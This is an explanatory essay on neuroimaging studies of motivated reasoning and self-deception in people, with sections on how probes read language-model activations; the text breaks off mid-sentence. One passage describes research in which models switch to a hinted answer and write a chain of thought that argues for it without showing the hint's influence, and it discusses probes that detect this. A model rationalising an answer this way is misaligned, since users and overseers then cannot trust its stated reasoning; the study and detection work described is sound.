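# Brain imaging of human motivated reasoning and what it offers the study of language models

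## The question, and how brains and language models are read

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered toward a conclusion that the reasoner prefers for reasons other than its truth. Psychologists long studied it through the answers people give. Since 2004 neuroscientists have also scanned people as they weigh unwelcome evidence, and since 2023 computer scientists have examined the internal activity of language models when a prompt pushes them toward a wrong answer. Researchers in both fields ask whether the brain or model records the evidence accurately but fails to use it, or whether the record itself is distorted.

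Clark (2006), in *Westen*, reported for Emory University that researchers imaged the brains of committed Democrats and Republicans during a reasoning task in the three months before the 2004 US presidential election. The partisans read a statement by a candidate, then information that contradicted it, and rated how badly the two clashed. A loyal supporter might read information that plainly contradicts the favoured candidate's statement and answer that the two hardly clash.

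The supporter may have skimmed the contradiction or taken it to mean something milder, so the brain kept no accurate record of it. Or the brain may have recorded it accurately, but the record doesn't affect how the supporter judges the candidate. Or the supporter may recognize that the candidate was inconsistent but refuse to admit it to a researcher.

Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, distinguish how a stimulus maps to neural activity (here, encoding) from how neural activity maps to a choice (readout). They stress that neural activity can carry information the animal cannot use. For instance, the precise timing of a neuron's impulses may carry information about what an animal sees, while the circuit downstream responds only to how many impulses arrive. In their example, an animal moves left for green and right for blue to earn a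 reward, so it has no reason to fake its choice. People do have reasons to fake theirs, so a third term, the report, is needed for the judgment or answer finally given.

| What went wrong | Accurate record of the contradiction? | What the supporter privately concludes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | No | Hardly any contradiction | "Hardly any" |
| Readout | Yes | Hardly any contradiction | "Hardly any" |
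| Report | Yes | A clear contradiction | "Hardly any" |

### Motives and self-deception

The standard psychological account is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task, and distinguishes two kinds. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. Accuracy goals lead people to use the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate, and directional goals lead them to use those most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

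Directional goals influence what people believe only within limits. Kunda argues that people try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias arises because they search memory for facts and rules that support that conclusion, find a one-sided sample, and do not notice that they would have found a different one had they wanted a different conclusion. Kunda describes experiments in which researchers led people to think introversion was desirable. Those people recalled introverted memories of themselves sooner and faster than people who had been led to think extraversion was desirable. But when researchers selected extraverts and introverts beforehand, the extraverts still rated themselves as clearly more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait was made to look better.

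Kunda's mechanism best fits the middle row of the table, because a memory that exists but never comes to mind is closer to a fault of readout than of encoding, but it does not rule out the other rows. In *Motivated explanation*, Patterson, Operskalski and Barbey (2015) list nine processes by which people generate and evaluate explanations, from memory search to the weighing of evidence, and treat each as a point where a motive could have an influence. They add that memories can become distorted when people form, store or retrieve them.

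Self-deception is a narrower idea. It means coming to hold or profess a welcome belief despite having, in some form, the evidence against it. So a supporter whose brain never registered the contradiction is biased but not self-deceived.

### Why the answer alone does not settle it

All three supporters in the table give the same rating, so the rating alone cannot show what produced it. More trials and careful statistics do not necessarily solve this problem. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (Park, Arazi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulation. The study examined how an early judgment about the position of discs on a screen changes the use of later evidence, and it modelled the neurons that encode such evidence. In one version of the model, the neurons encoded samples less precisely when those samples contradicted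 the earlier judgment. In another, the encoding was intact but the readout was noisy. In a third, the readout weighted the neurons in a way that did not match the pattern carrying the information. The versions produced identical behaviour and could be distinguished only by their simulated neural activity. None of them included a participant who lies, which would be another way to produce the same answers.

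There is also an older ambiguity about whether motives are needed to explain the findings. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the whole body of research on motivated reasoning without them, arguing that people might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. For example, a Democrat who has trusted a candidate for years has some reason to doubt a report that the candidate lied.

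Behavioural experiments can narrow down where a bias arises by varying when people are given a motive. Kunda cites work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who told people that they would have to justify their judgments to others. The warning reduced several biases when it came before people saw the information but had no effect when it came after. If people had only been adjusting their answers for an audience, a late warning should have worked as well as an early one, so Kunda concludes that the motive affected the initial encoding and processing. This is decent evidence against a fault in reporting, but it concerns the wish to be accurate and cannot show how the people who stayed biased had encoded the information.

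### Reading a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, they burn more oxygen, but the increased blood supply usually more than replaces it, so the blood there becomes richer in oxygen. The scanner detects this change in each voxel, a block of tissue typically a little over two millimetres on a side. Blood responds slowly, which limits the method to a timescale of seconds, as the article *Magnetoencephalography* explains.

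The blood signal that fMRI measures is also more loosely linked to neural activity than coloured brain maps suggest. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen consumption alongside the ordinary fMRI signal in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen consumption moved the opposite way. The mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions whose signal falls during mental arithmetic and rises when people recall their own past. In some of these voxels, arithmetic lowered the signal by 0.29% while oxygen consumption rose by 1.68%. If a region's signal falls when a partisan reads bad news, the region may therefore not have been less active.

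Researchers usually report fMRI results as a contrast, which is activity in one condition minus activity in another. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains that the two conditions should share their inputs (words on a screen, say) and outputs (a button press) and differ only in the thinking between, so that any remaining activity can be attributed to that thinking. To study a partisan, one might take brain activity while the partisan considers a contradiction by the favoured candidate and subtract activity while the partisan considers one by a neutral celebrity. But the candidate is also more familiar and more exciting to the partisan, and the contrast includes the effects of those differences too. Even a clean contrast shows only that a region is active during a mental process. As *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal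 Imaging Evidence* points out, it does not show that the process took place whenever the region is active. Neuroscientists call inferring the process from the activity reverse inference.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures neural activity directly rather than through changes in blood flow. Its superconducting sensors detect, millisecond by millisecond, the tiny magnetic fields that currents in neurons produce outside the head. Hari and Parkkonen (2015) note in *The brain timewise* that a measurable signal requires tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons acting together, and that each sensor receives a mixture of signals from several sources. Researchers therefore need a model of the sources to work out where a signal began. MEG's advantage is its precise timing. Single MEG responses contain information about simple visual features by about 50 milliseconds after a picture appears, well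 before anyone could give a considered answer.

Decoding tests what an experimenter can recover from a pattern of activity, while a contrast measures how much activity there is. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the procedure with a person who looks at stripes of two orientations. Each look yields one number per voxel, so 200 voxels make it a point in a 200-dimensional space. A linear classifier, which is a simple program, uses part of the data to find the flat boundary that best separates the two orientations. The experimenter then tests the boundary on the remaining looks, repeats the process with different portions held back, and averages the scores. If the average is reliably above chance, the activity carries information about orientation.

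Decoding information from brain activity does not show that the brain uses it. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, observe that a powerful decoder could probably sort photographs by their content from recordings of the retina, though that is not what the retina is for. Ritchie and colleagues point out that direction of motion is easier to decode from the primary visual cortex than from a region called MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode it and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Successful decoding is therefore evidence only that the activity carries the information. Showing that the brain reads it out requires a further test that ties the decoded evidence to the person's answer, and Park and colleagues use measures from information theory for this. A failure to decode is even harder to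 interpret, because the information can be in a pattern too fine for the scanner to detect or too complex for the classifier to separate.

### Reading a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector, drawing partly on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector that is updated this way at each token is called the residual stream. The model uses the last token's final vector to score every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

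Many models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is sometimes a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, meaning material in the prompt that favours one answer. In one of their examples, a model picked A without the hint and B when a tag in the prompt marked B as correct. Its chain of thought argued for B, and a second model checking the text found no sign of the hint's influence.

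For the experimenter, access is far better than with a brain. Anyone who runs an open model can copy out every number in the residual stream, at every layer and token, without noise, and can put the same question to the same model again with one line changed. No scanner allows that with a partisan, who has already read the first version. What the numbers mean is another matter, and here researchers use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations. It is decoding under another name. The simplest kind is linear. Given the residual-stream vector r, it computes

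p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·r + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the label applies (that a statement is true, for example), w is a list of weights, one for each number in r, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples. With only two numbers in the stream, r = (2, −1), weights (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the sum w·r + b is 1 and p is about 0.73. Mirtaheri and Belkin mostly use a non-linear probe, which did better than linear ones on their task. The retina example applies here: the more a probe can compute for itself, the less its success reveals about what the model makes use of.

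The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive item gets the higher score. Suppose a probe for truth gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

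The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five scores were halved, it would still be 0.83, but every score would be below 0.5, so a cut-off there would label every statement false. A hint could therefore lower every score without changing the AUROC, so the raw scores are worth checking too.

This matters to people who study models because it affects what they can detect. When a model gives a user the wrong answer the user hoped for, its residual stream may still represent that answer as false. A probe for truth can then in principle expose the mismatch, however persuasive the chain of thought. If the hint has changed that representation, the same probe will rate the wrong answer as true. Park and colleagues draw a similar distinction for people, who might learn to correct a faulty readout but cannot recover evidence that the brain encoded poorly. A model may be able to recover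 such evidence, because the text stays in the prompt and later steps can use it again.

Another way to detect motivated reasoning from a model's internals is to look for the influence of the hint, regardless of which answer is true. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would switch to the hinted answer. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did about as well as a separate language model, GPT-5 nano, that read the whole chain of thought. After the reasoning was complete, the probes did better. Such a probe could work even if the model's internal record of the correct answer had changed. But their scheme also counts a model as "motivated" when the hint moves it from a wrong answer to a right one, so a positive result doesn't show which answer the model had registered as correct.

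## Self-deception measured in the body and the brain, 1979 to 2026

To learn whether someone who denies a fact has nonetheless recorded it, a researcher has to measure the record separately from the denial. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, tried to do this with people who listened to recordings of voices, including their own. They began with a definition. In their view a person is self-deceived if, and only if, four conditions hold:

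1. The person holds two beliefs that contradict each other.
2. The person holds both at the same time.
3. The person is unaware of one of them.
4. The person has a motive for being unaware of it.

The third condition eases an old puzzle. In *Real Self-Deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1998) explains that if deceiving oneself works like deceiving somebody else, the self-deceiver must believe the truth and the falsehood at the same time, which looks impossible. It looks less impossible if one of the beliefs is hidden from the self-deceiver.

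Even so, the conditions are hard to meet. A partisan who reads that a favoured candidate lied, and finds a reason to dismiss the report, has the evidence but may never believe that the candidate lied. Many people would call that self-deception, yet it doesn't meet the first condition.

### Voices and sweat

In the first experiment, 60 undergraduates tried to identify recorded voices. Gur and Sackeim took the spoken answer as a sign of one belief and looked for signs of a contrary belief in bodily reactions recorded as the person answered, as Mele describes. One of these was skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat. People tend to show this response when they recognize a voice. Some showed it even when they said that a recording of themselves was somebody else.

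Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people had identified the voice correctly at some level while denying it. They checked, both openly and more discreetly, whether people knew about their mistakes, and found that they did not. The evidence for a motive came partly from correlations and partly from a second experiment, in which 60 undergraduates first experienced either success or failure. Those who had failed made more mistakes about their own voices, presumably because they were less keen to hear themselves. Those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's voices.

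This design suits the question of encoding and report well because it measures both at the same moment and for the same voice. It is much less clear that the bodily measurement detects a belief. Mele objects that the body may react to weaker evidence than a belief requires, and Sackeim accepted in 1988 that the response does not demonstrate a belief. Suppose recordings are scored from 0 to 10 for likeness to one's own voice, and that the skin responds at 4 but people say "that's me" only at 6. A recording that scores 5 will produce both a response and a denial, with no hidden belief and no motive. Success and failure could still shift the threshold for speaking, making people less ready to say "that's me" after a failure and more ready after a success.

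Mele's objection weakens the four conditions more than the broader idea of self-deception. A body that reacts at 5 has recorded something about the voice that the spoken answer leaves out, whether or not that counts as a belief. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, raised a more serious problem. They found almost exactly the same results when the voice was not the listener's own. Mele adds that these were the voices of acquaintances, so the skin response may mean only that a voice is familiar. A person can find a voice familiar and think it belongs to someone else without contradiction, and the body need not have recorded the fact that the person denies ("this is me"). Gibbins and Douglas also offered other explanations for the evidence about motives, and argued that the burden of proof still lay with Gur and Sackeim.

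Skin conductance also changes for reasons that have little to do with recognition. Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues (2026), in *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, gave 32 people sets of puzzles and told them after each set, at random, that they were "certainly" or "probably" among the best or the worst. Participants then had to persuade a supposed expert in lie detection that they were among the best by answering yes to every question. Their skin responses were about 44% larger when they had been told they were "certainly" among the worst than when they had been told they were "certainly" among the best. The responses were about 16% larger after "probably" feedback than after being told they were "certainly" among the best.

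Romano Cappi and colleagues suggest that the uncertain cases may meet the 1979 conditions, with the participant's high opinion of themselves as one belief and the uncertain feedback as the other. This interpretation is weak because "I am among the best" does not contradict "you are probably among the best", and the researchers pooled that message with "you are probably among the worst". They kept only the trials in which participants had already rated themselves among the best, so the high opinion may have been real. But the researchers had instructed participants to give the "yes" answer that accompanied the skin response.

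Other researchers tried to infer the hidden belief from behaviour. In a 1984 experiment that Mele discusses, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people hold a forearm in cold water until they could no longer stand it, and then do it again. Before the second attempt, they told some people that a higher tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that a lower tolerance was. Many changed their times in the direction that indicated good health, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele replies that the results don't require this second belief. To keep an arm in the water, people need only want a healthy heart and know which result would indicate one.

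Mele's own account does not require the hidden belief. He argues that people deceive themselves when a motive biases how they treat evidence and they end up with a false belief that their evidence counts against. One of his examples is an earlier experiment by Kunda, in which 161 students read an article warning that caffeine could cause breast disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and men showed no such pattern. Mele suggests that the women who consumed a lot may have read the article less carefully or searched it harder for flaws. Their ratings fit either explanation, though careless readers would remember the warning poorly, while readers searching for flaws could remember it very well and still discount it.

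### Disrupting the medial prefrontal cortex

Starting in 2007, the neuroscientist Julian Keenan and several groups of co-authors used transcranial magnetic stimulation to study flattering self-judgments. In this technique, a coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs the cortex underneath. They mainly targeted the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies along the midline behind the forehead and is often active when people think about themselves.

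A scan can show that a region is active while people flatter themselves, but not whether the region is producing the flattery or reacting to it. If people flatter themselves less when a pulse disturbs the region, and pulses elsewhere make no difference, the region was probably contributing to their answers.

Kwan, Barrios and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the neural correlates of self-enhancement bias*, asked 12 people to rate themselves and their best friend on desirable and undesirable traits. During sham stimulation, which imitates the procedure without disturbing the brain, people gave themselves more desirable traits and fewer undesirable ones than they gave their friend. Pulses to the medial prefrontal cortex reduced this gap, but pulses to two comparison sites, the supplementary motor area and the precuneus, did not.

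The effect seems to depend on what people are flattering themselves about. Barrios, Kwan and colleagues (2008), in *Elucidating the neural correlates of egoistic and moralistic self-enhancement*, had people decide whether words described them. Some words were egoistic (roughly, about talent or status) and others were moralistic (about virtue). Pulses to the medial prefrontal cortex reduced self-enhancement on the egoistic words but did not affect judgments about the moralistic ones. This is some evidence that the pulses did more than make people answer carelessly, since carelessness should have affected both.

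Neither experiment could establish that a particular flattering answer was false, because some people really are cleverer than their best friend. Amati, Oh and colleagues (2010), in *Overclaiming and the medial prefrontal cortex*, avoided this problem by including invented items. They told 11 people that they were taking a cultural IQ test and asked whether they knew each item on a list. Half the items were real, such as Ayn Rand, and half were invented, such as "Murphy's Last Ride". Each person saw 36 items under each of four conditions and received a single pulse half a second after each item appeared. Overall, people claimed to know 58% of the real items and 34% of the invented ones.

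For each condition, Amati and colleagues took the number of real items a person claimed to know and subtracted the number of invented ones. A person who claimed to know every real item and no invented ones would score 18.

| Site of the pulse | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sham | 2.8 |
| Supplementary motor area | 2.7 |
| Precuneus | 4.0 |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 5.5 |

Only the medial prefrontal score differed reliably from sham. The researchers did not report comparing it directly with the precuneus score, so it is unclear how specific the effect is to one region.

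Amati and colleagues interpret the result as a reduction in overclaiming, but the pulses may instead have helped people tell real items from invented ones. The overall rate of yes answers did not differ detectably between the sites, so the higher score probably reflects more claims to know real items as well as fewer claims to know invented ones. People who had simply become more modest would have said yes less often to both. Amati and colleagues also raise the possibility that stimulation stopped the invented items from seeming familiar. People answered faster under medial prefrontal stimulation, about 499 milliseconds after the pulse compared with 618 under sham. The researchers take this to mean that people were reflecting less on the impression they made, but people would also answer faster if they could tell the items apart more easily.

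None of these experiments tests the 1979 conditions. The unwelcome fact in the overclaiming task is "I have never heard of this", and someone who says yes to "Murphy's Last Ride" may have registered that fact and bluffed, or may really have found the name familiar. Amati and colleagues write that overclaiming could be as deliberate as an outright lie or no more than a failure to separate signal from noise. Disrupting a brain region can show that it contributes to an answer, but not what information it holds. A pulse to the medial prefrontal cortex can also change activity in areas connected to it, so that region may not be acting alone.

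Keenan's later writing goes well beyond these results. In the review *Self-Enhancement and the Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Yasin, Fierst and colleagues (2022), with Keenan as last author, propose that the prefrontal cortex evolved partly to sustain self-enhancement, an idea they describe as entirely theoretical.

### Faking on instruction

Farrow, Burgess and colleagues (2015), in *Neural correlates of self-deception and impression-management*, scanned 20 people with fMRI while they filled in the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding. Some questions in this questionnaire are meant to detect self-deception, meaning an inflated self-image that the person honestly holds. Others are meant to detect impression management, meaning an effort to look good to an audience. Participants answered under two instructions, "fake good" (give the most desirable impression possible) and "fake bad" (give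 an undesirable one).

The instructions changed people's impression-management scores more than their self-deception scores, as one would expect if impression management is the more deliberate of the two. But people who follow an instruction to fake are not deceiving themselves on either set of questions. They know the honest answer and deliberately give a different one. Because they hold only one belief and are aware of it, the experiment does not meet Gur and Sackeim's first or third condition. They are like the partisan who sees the candidate's contradiction but won't admit it to a researcher.

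The scans are least informative about the flattering answers. Farrow and colleagues found no activity above their statistical threshold when people faked good, and suggest that people may do this so often that it has become their default. That may be right, but a study of 20 people can easily miss a modest effect. Faking bad took people longer and was associated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region lower down on the side of the frontal lobe. This activity may therefore reflect the effort of constructing an unfamiliar answer. The medial prefrontal cortex is also active in other studies of the self, but inferring self-deception from that would be a reverse inference.

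### Answers left in view

A better experiment would let people flatter themselves without telling them to. In *Self-deception*, Mei, Ke and colleagues (2023) gave people a chance to cheat and then asked how good they were at the task. Participants had to pick the largest of four groups of dots while the correct answer was shown in the corner of the screen. They were told they could look at it but should avoid doing so. After each trial, participants learned whether they had been right and predicted whether they could solve an equally hard problem without seeing the answer. A bonus for accurate predictions discouraged them from exaggerating to cover up their cheating. They then did the problems without the answers, rated their own skill on a seven-point scale, and repeated the task a week later with no answers shown at any stage.

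The researchers used a statistical model to separate ordinary misjudgment from the additional error that appeared when answers were visible. In simplified form, it gives the probability that someone predicts success as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d + n + c))

where a is the person's ability, d is the difficulty of the problem, n is the person's usual error in predicting their own performance, and c is the additional error when answers are on display. If ability matches difficulty and n is zero, a person with c = 0 predicts success half the time. With c = 0.5 the figure rises to 62%, and with c = −0.5 it falls to 38%.

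In the first study, 77 people had an answer they could read at a glance. Another 75 had one written in Chinese and turned upside down, so they could hardly read it without noticing they were cheating. Both groups cheated, but the first cheated more. Neither group overestimated itself on average (c was close to zero in both), as some people predicted too much success and others too little.

Overprediction alone is weak evidence of self-deception. In a similar behavioural study, *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, both the group given answer hints and the control group predicted higher scores than they went on to get. The researchers counted only the group with hints as self-deceived. They based this on the information each group had, reasoning that the hints were evidence against a high opinion of oneself.

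Mei and colleagues instead base their argument on how people's ratings of their own skill correlated with other measures. In the group with the hard-to-read answers, the ratings rose with real ability (a correlation of 0.33). In the group with the easy answers, they were only weakly related to ability (0.14) and rose with c (0.27). Mei and colleagues conclude that easy cheating let people base their self-image on error. But the difference between 0.33 and 0.14 is unremarkable for groups of this size (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.2), and the difference between the correlations with c (0.27 and 0.07) is no more reliable. People who keep predicting success would also be expected to rate themselves as skilled, since both express the same opinion.

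Two further studies, which also recorded brain activity, did find the link between c and self-rated skill again. In one, 55 people wore electrodes on the scalp, and the researchers averaged the electrical response to each kind of trial, a measure known as an event-related potential (ERP). They examined a slow wave over the front of the head between half a second and one second after the dots appeared. When predictions were wrong, the wave was more positive in people who tended to overestimate themselves (0.5 microvolts on average) than in people who tended to underestimate themselves (−0.5). The groups did not differ when predictions were right.

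Mei and colleagues suggest that the overestimators encoded their inflated performance more deeply, and so remembered it better when they rated their skill. But the two groups usually make different kinds of wrong prediction. Overestimators answer correctly with the solution in view, predict success, and then fail without it, while underestimators predict failure and then succeed. In these trials the overestimators had probably copied more of the answers and had more often just decided that they could do the problem, and either difference might produce the wave.

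The last study used fMRI with 33 people. Mei and colleagues subtracted activity during trials with right predictions from activity during trials with wrong ones, and related the difference to c. They report in their results that people with higher c showed a smaller difference in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, but write in their discussion that higher activity there went with a stronger tendency to overestimate. They do not reconcile the two statements, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Neither brain study included a group with hard-to-read answers, which the researchers acknowledge would have been a useful control.

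The experiment tests the 1979 conditions only in part. It lets people form their own opinion of themselves, but their motive is harder to establish. Mei and colleagues also count people who underestimate themselves as self-deceived, on the view that a low opinion can protect a person from disappointment, but they did not measure whether anyone had that motive. The experiment does not test for the contradictory belief at all. For someone who thinks they are good at the task, that belief would be "I copied that answer". The researchers estimated how much each person cheated by comparing performance with and without the answers, so they could not identify which answers were copied and look there for a record of the copying.

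## Partisans in the scanner during the 2004 election

In *Neural bases of motivated reasoning*, Westen and colleagues (2006) used fMRI to scan 30 committed partisans during the 2004 presidential campaign between George W. Bush and John Kerry. All were men, half Bush supporters and half Kerry supporters, and each earned $50, as Carey reported in *Partisan Thought Is Unconscious*. The researchers knew exactly what the unwelcome evidence was because they had written much of it themselves, unlike in the cheating experiment, where nobody could tell which answers a person had copied.

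Each man read 18 sets of slides, six about Bush, six about Kerry and six about politically neutral men such as the actor Tom Hanks. Every set contained a contradiction. Westen (2012), in *Das politische Gehirn*, explains that the team edited or invented many of the quotations and mixed them with real ones to make them believable. The order of the slides appears in Mixing Memory's *Motivated Reasoning II* (2006), a blog post about the study. One of the Kerry sets began with two letters from the first Gulf War:

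1. Kerry writes to a constituent who opposes the war. He shares the constituent's concerns, he says, and has voted to give economic sanctions more time.
2. Seven days later, Kerry thanks another constituent for supporting military action. He says he has backed the response of President Bush (the elder) "strongly and unequivocally" from the outset.
3. The participant considers whether Kerry's statements and actions are inconsistent.
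4. He rates how far he agrees that they are, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).
5. He reads an exculpatory statement that explains the inconsistency away. For these letters, one can imagine a note saying that an aide had sent the wrong reply.
6. He considers whether the statements and actions are "not quite as inconsistent as they first appeared".
7. He rates how far he agrees with that, on the same scale.

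A high number on slide 4 means the participant sees a contradiction, while on slide 7 it means he has softened his view of the contradiction.

The first ratings depended heavily on party. Westen writes that partisans, on average, rated the opponent's contradictions close to 4 and their own candidate's closer to 2. The researchers describe the two parties' ratings as mirror images in a figure legend that Bownds reproduces on a blog. Democrats and Republicans did not differ in how they rated the neutral men. Both parties read the same Kerry sets, so the gap cannot be explained by Kerry's contradictions being harder to spot than Bush's.

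The gap is good evidence of partisan bias in the ordinary sense, but weaker evidence of a motive. Kahan, who studies political disagreement over facts, proposes an experimental design to distinguish motivated reasoning from a truth-seeking process in which people combine new evidence with their existing beliefs. A supporter who already trusted Kerry could reconcile the letters, since a senator could back the president's response in general and still want to try sanctions for longer. A supporter who knew Kerry's record well might also suspect that somebody had tampered with a quotation, and in many cases would have been right.

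### What the scans compared

Mixing Memory quotes the contrasts at length from a manuscript that Westen's team circulated before publication. There are 28 participants in the manuscript and 30 in the published abstract, so some other details may differ too. But the published legend that Bownds reproduces lists the same main regions for the comparison with neutral men.

Several of these regions lie on the surfaces where the brain's two halves face each other. The anterior cingulate cortex is towards the front, with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex below and in front of it. The posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus are towards the back. The orbitofrontal cortex sits above the eyes, and the insula is a fold of cortex hidden under the side of the brain. The ventral striatum is deeper still, and studies of reward often find activity there.

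| Contrast in the manuscript | What changed | What the researchers took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Own candidate's contradiction minus a neutral man's contradiction | More activity in the anterior cingulate, ventromedial prefrontal cortex, posterior cingulate, precuneus and inferior parietal cortex | Emotional processing, moral evaluation and judgments of forgivability |
| Own candidate's contradiction minus his exculpation | More activity in the left insula, left inferior frontal cortex, orbitofrontal cortex, precuneus, and the hippocampus and cortex beside it | Negative emotion, evaluation and perhaps a search of memory for excuses |
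| Considering the contradiction (slide 3) minus reading it (slide 2), own candidate | More activity in the ventral striatum, anterior cingulate and left inferior parietal cortex, and less in the insula and lateral orbitofrontal cortex | Reward, effortful rationalization and relief from distress |

The manuscript also included a contrast that Mixing Memory skips as too complex, noting only that the results agreed with the first two in the table.

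The comparison with neutral men is the best controlled, but a Kerry supporter had probably thought and argued about Kerry far more than about Tom Hanks. Comparing responses to the two candidates' contradictions would help separate bias from familiarity, because by the autumn of 2004 partisans had presumably thought a great deal about both men. Derbyshire (2007) reports in *A brainless analysis of American politics* that the emotional areas responded to contradictions by the partisans' own candidate but not to those by his opponent. That would suggest familiarity isn't the whole explanation, provided that the two conditions differed when compared directly. A response can pass a statistical threshold in one condition and miss it in another even if the two responses differ very little.

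Derbyshire, a psychologist, also objects that nearby sinuses are known to distort the signal from these regions. The objection applies mainly to the orbitofrontal and ventromedial cortex, which lie close to the air-filled sinuses. A steady distortion would largely cancel when one condition is subtracted from another, so it is more likely to have hidden or displaced activity than to have created it. The posterior cingulate and precuneus are far from the sinuses, but they belong to the default mode network, where Epp and colleagues found that the blood signal and oxygen consumption moved in opposite directions especially often.

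The second contrast compares an unwelcome revision of what the participant has just read with a welcome one, which is a sensible way to isolate the threat. But the exculpation always came later, after the participant had already considered the matter and given a rating, so the contradiction might have produced more activity simply because it was newer and more surprising. Running the same subtraction on the neutral sets would show roughly how much of the difference was due to partisanship.

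### The claim about reward

The comparison of slides 2 and 3 is the weakest of the three, yet it produced the study's most famous claim. Westen told Clark that partisans got "massively reinforced" once they reached their biased conclusions, and compared the activity to what addicts get from a fix. The researchers had not predicted this result, and Mixing Memory describes the comparison as exploratory. The published abstract does not list the ventral striatum among the active regions.

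Slide 2 presents a new and damaging fact, while slide 3 only gives the participant time to think. Moving from one to the other might change activity in the striatum no matter whom the slides are about. To tie the change to partisanship, one would have to subtract the corresponding change for the neutral men. If a Kerry supporter's signal rose by 3 units between the slides for both Kerry and Tom Hanks, partisan loyalty would not explain the rise. Mixing Memory's description of the comparison does not include this subtraction.

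The blood signal is also too slow to time a mental change precisely. Westen writes that, as far as the team could tell, partisans' brains usually shut down the distress before they had read slide 3, but some of what the scanner picks up during slide 3 is left over from slide 2.

The accounts disagree on when the reward signal appeared. The Association for Psychological Science's *This is Your Brain on Politics* places it at the exculpatory slide, two slides later than the manuscript, which places it at slide 3. The timing affects the interpretation because a supporter who has just learned that the candidate has a good excuse may be pleased without having reasoned badly. On slide 3 the supporter has not yet been given an excuse, so any pleasure would have to come from one the supporter had thought up, or from something unrelated to the candidate.

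### What a subtraction leaves out

In their contrasts, Westen and colleagues also found no additional activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the upper, outer part of the frontal lobe that is often active during deliberate reasoning. Journalists turned this into a claim that partisans do not think. Dick Meyer of CBS News, quoted in Mixing Memory, wrote that the men "didn't even fire up the thinking parts of their brains". Shermer, in *The Political Brain*, called the region "quiescent".

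A contrast between two conditions cannot show that a brain region was inactive, because activity common to both conditions cancels out. Suppose that judging a contradiction raises dorsolateral activity by 5 units above rest, whoever the contradiction is about, and that anterior cingulate activity rises by 3 units for the partisan's own candidate and by 1 for Tom Hanks. Subtraction gives 5 − 5 = 0 for the dorsolateral cortex and 3 − 1 = 2 for the cingulate. The published image would show a bright cingulate and a blank dorsolateral cortex, even though the dorsolateral cortex was more active in both conditions.

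If the region had been inactive for the partisan's own candidate, its activity would have been 0 for him and 5 for Tom Hanks. The difference would be −5, which subtracting in the other direction would reveal. A difference near zero suggests that the men reasoned about their own candidate roughly as much as about Tom Hanks, or that any difference was too small to detect in 30 people.

Emory University and Westen also overstated the finding, not only journalists. In a 2006 press release, *Partisans May Hear State of the Union Speech Differently*, Emory said that the brain's "cool reasoning parts" had "stayed dull". Westen, writing in HuffPost's *Winning Hearts and Minds*, described the circuits for dispassionate reasoning as apparently "in a persistently vegetative state". He was more careful when he told Clark that the team "did not see any increased activation" in those areas, which is accurate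 relative to the baseline used for comparison.

The contrasts do not establish the published abstract's conclusion that motivated reasoning is "qualitatively distinct" from reasoning without a strong emotional stake. If people reasoned the same way in both cases but also reacted emotionally when they had a stake, the scans would show the same pattern of extra activity in regions associated with emotion and no difference in regions associated with reasoning.

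### From an active region to a mental process

Even where the contrasts did find a difference, the researchers had to infer the mental process behind it. They read activity in the insula as negative emotion and activity in the striatum as reward because earlier studies had linked those regions to those processes. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, points out that this reasoning, called reverse inference, is not logically valid, since something other than reward may also activate the striatum.

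Such an inference can still provide evidence, and Poldrack uses Bayes' theorem to work out how much. Let X be a mental process and Z activity in a region. Then

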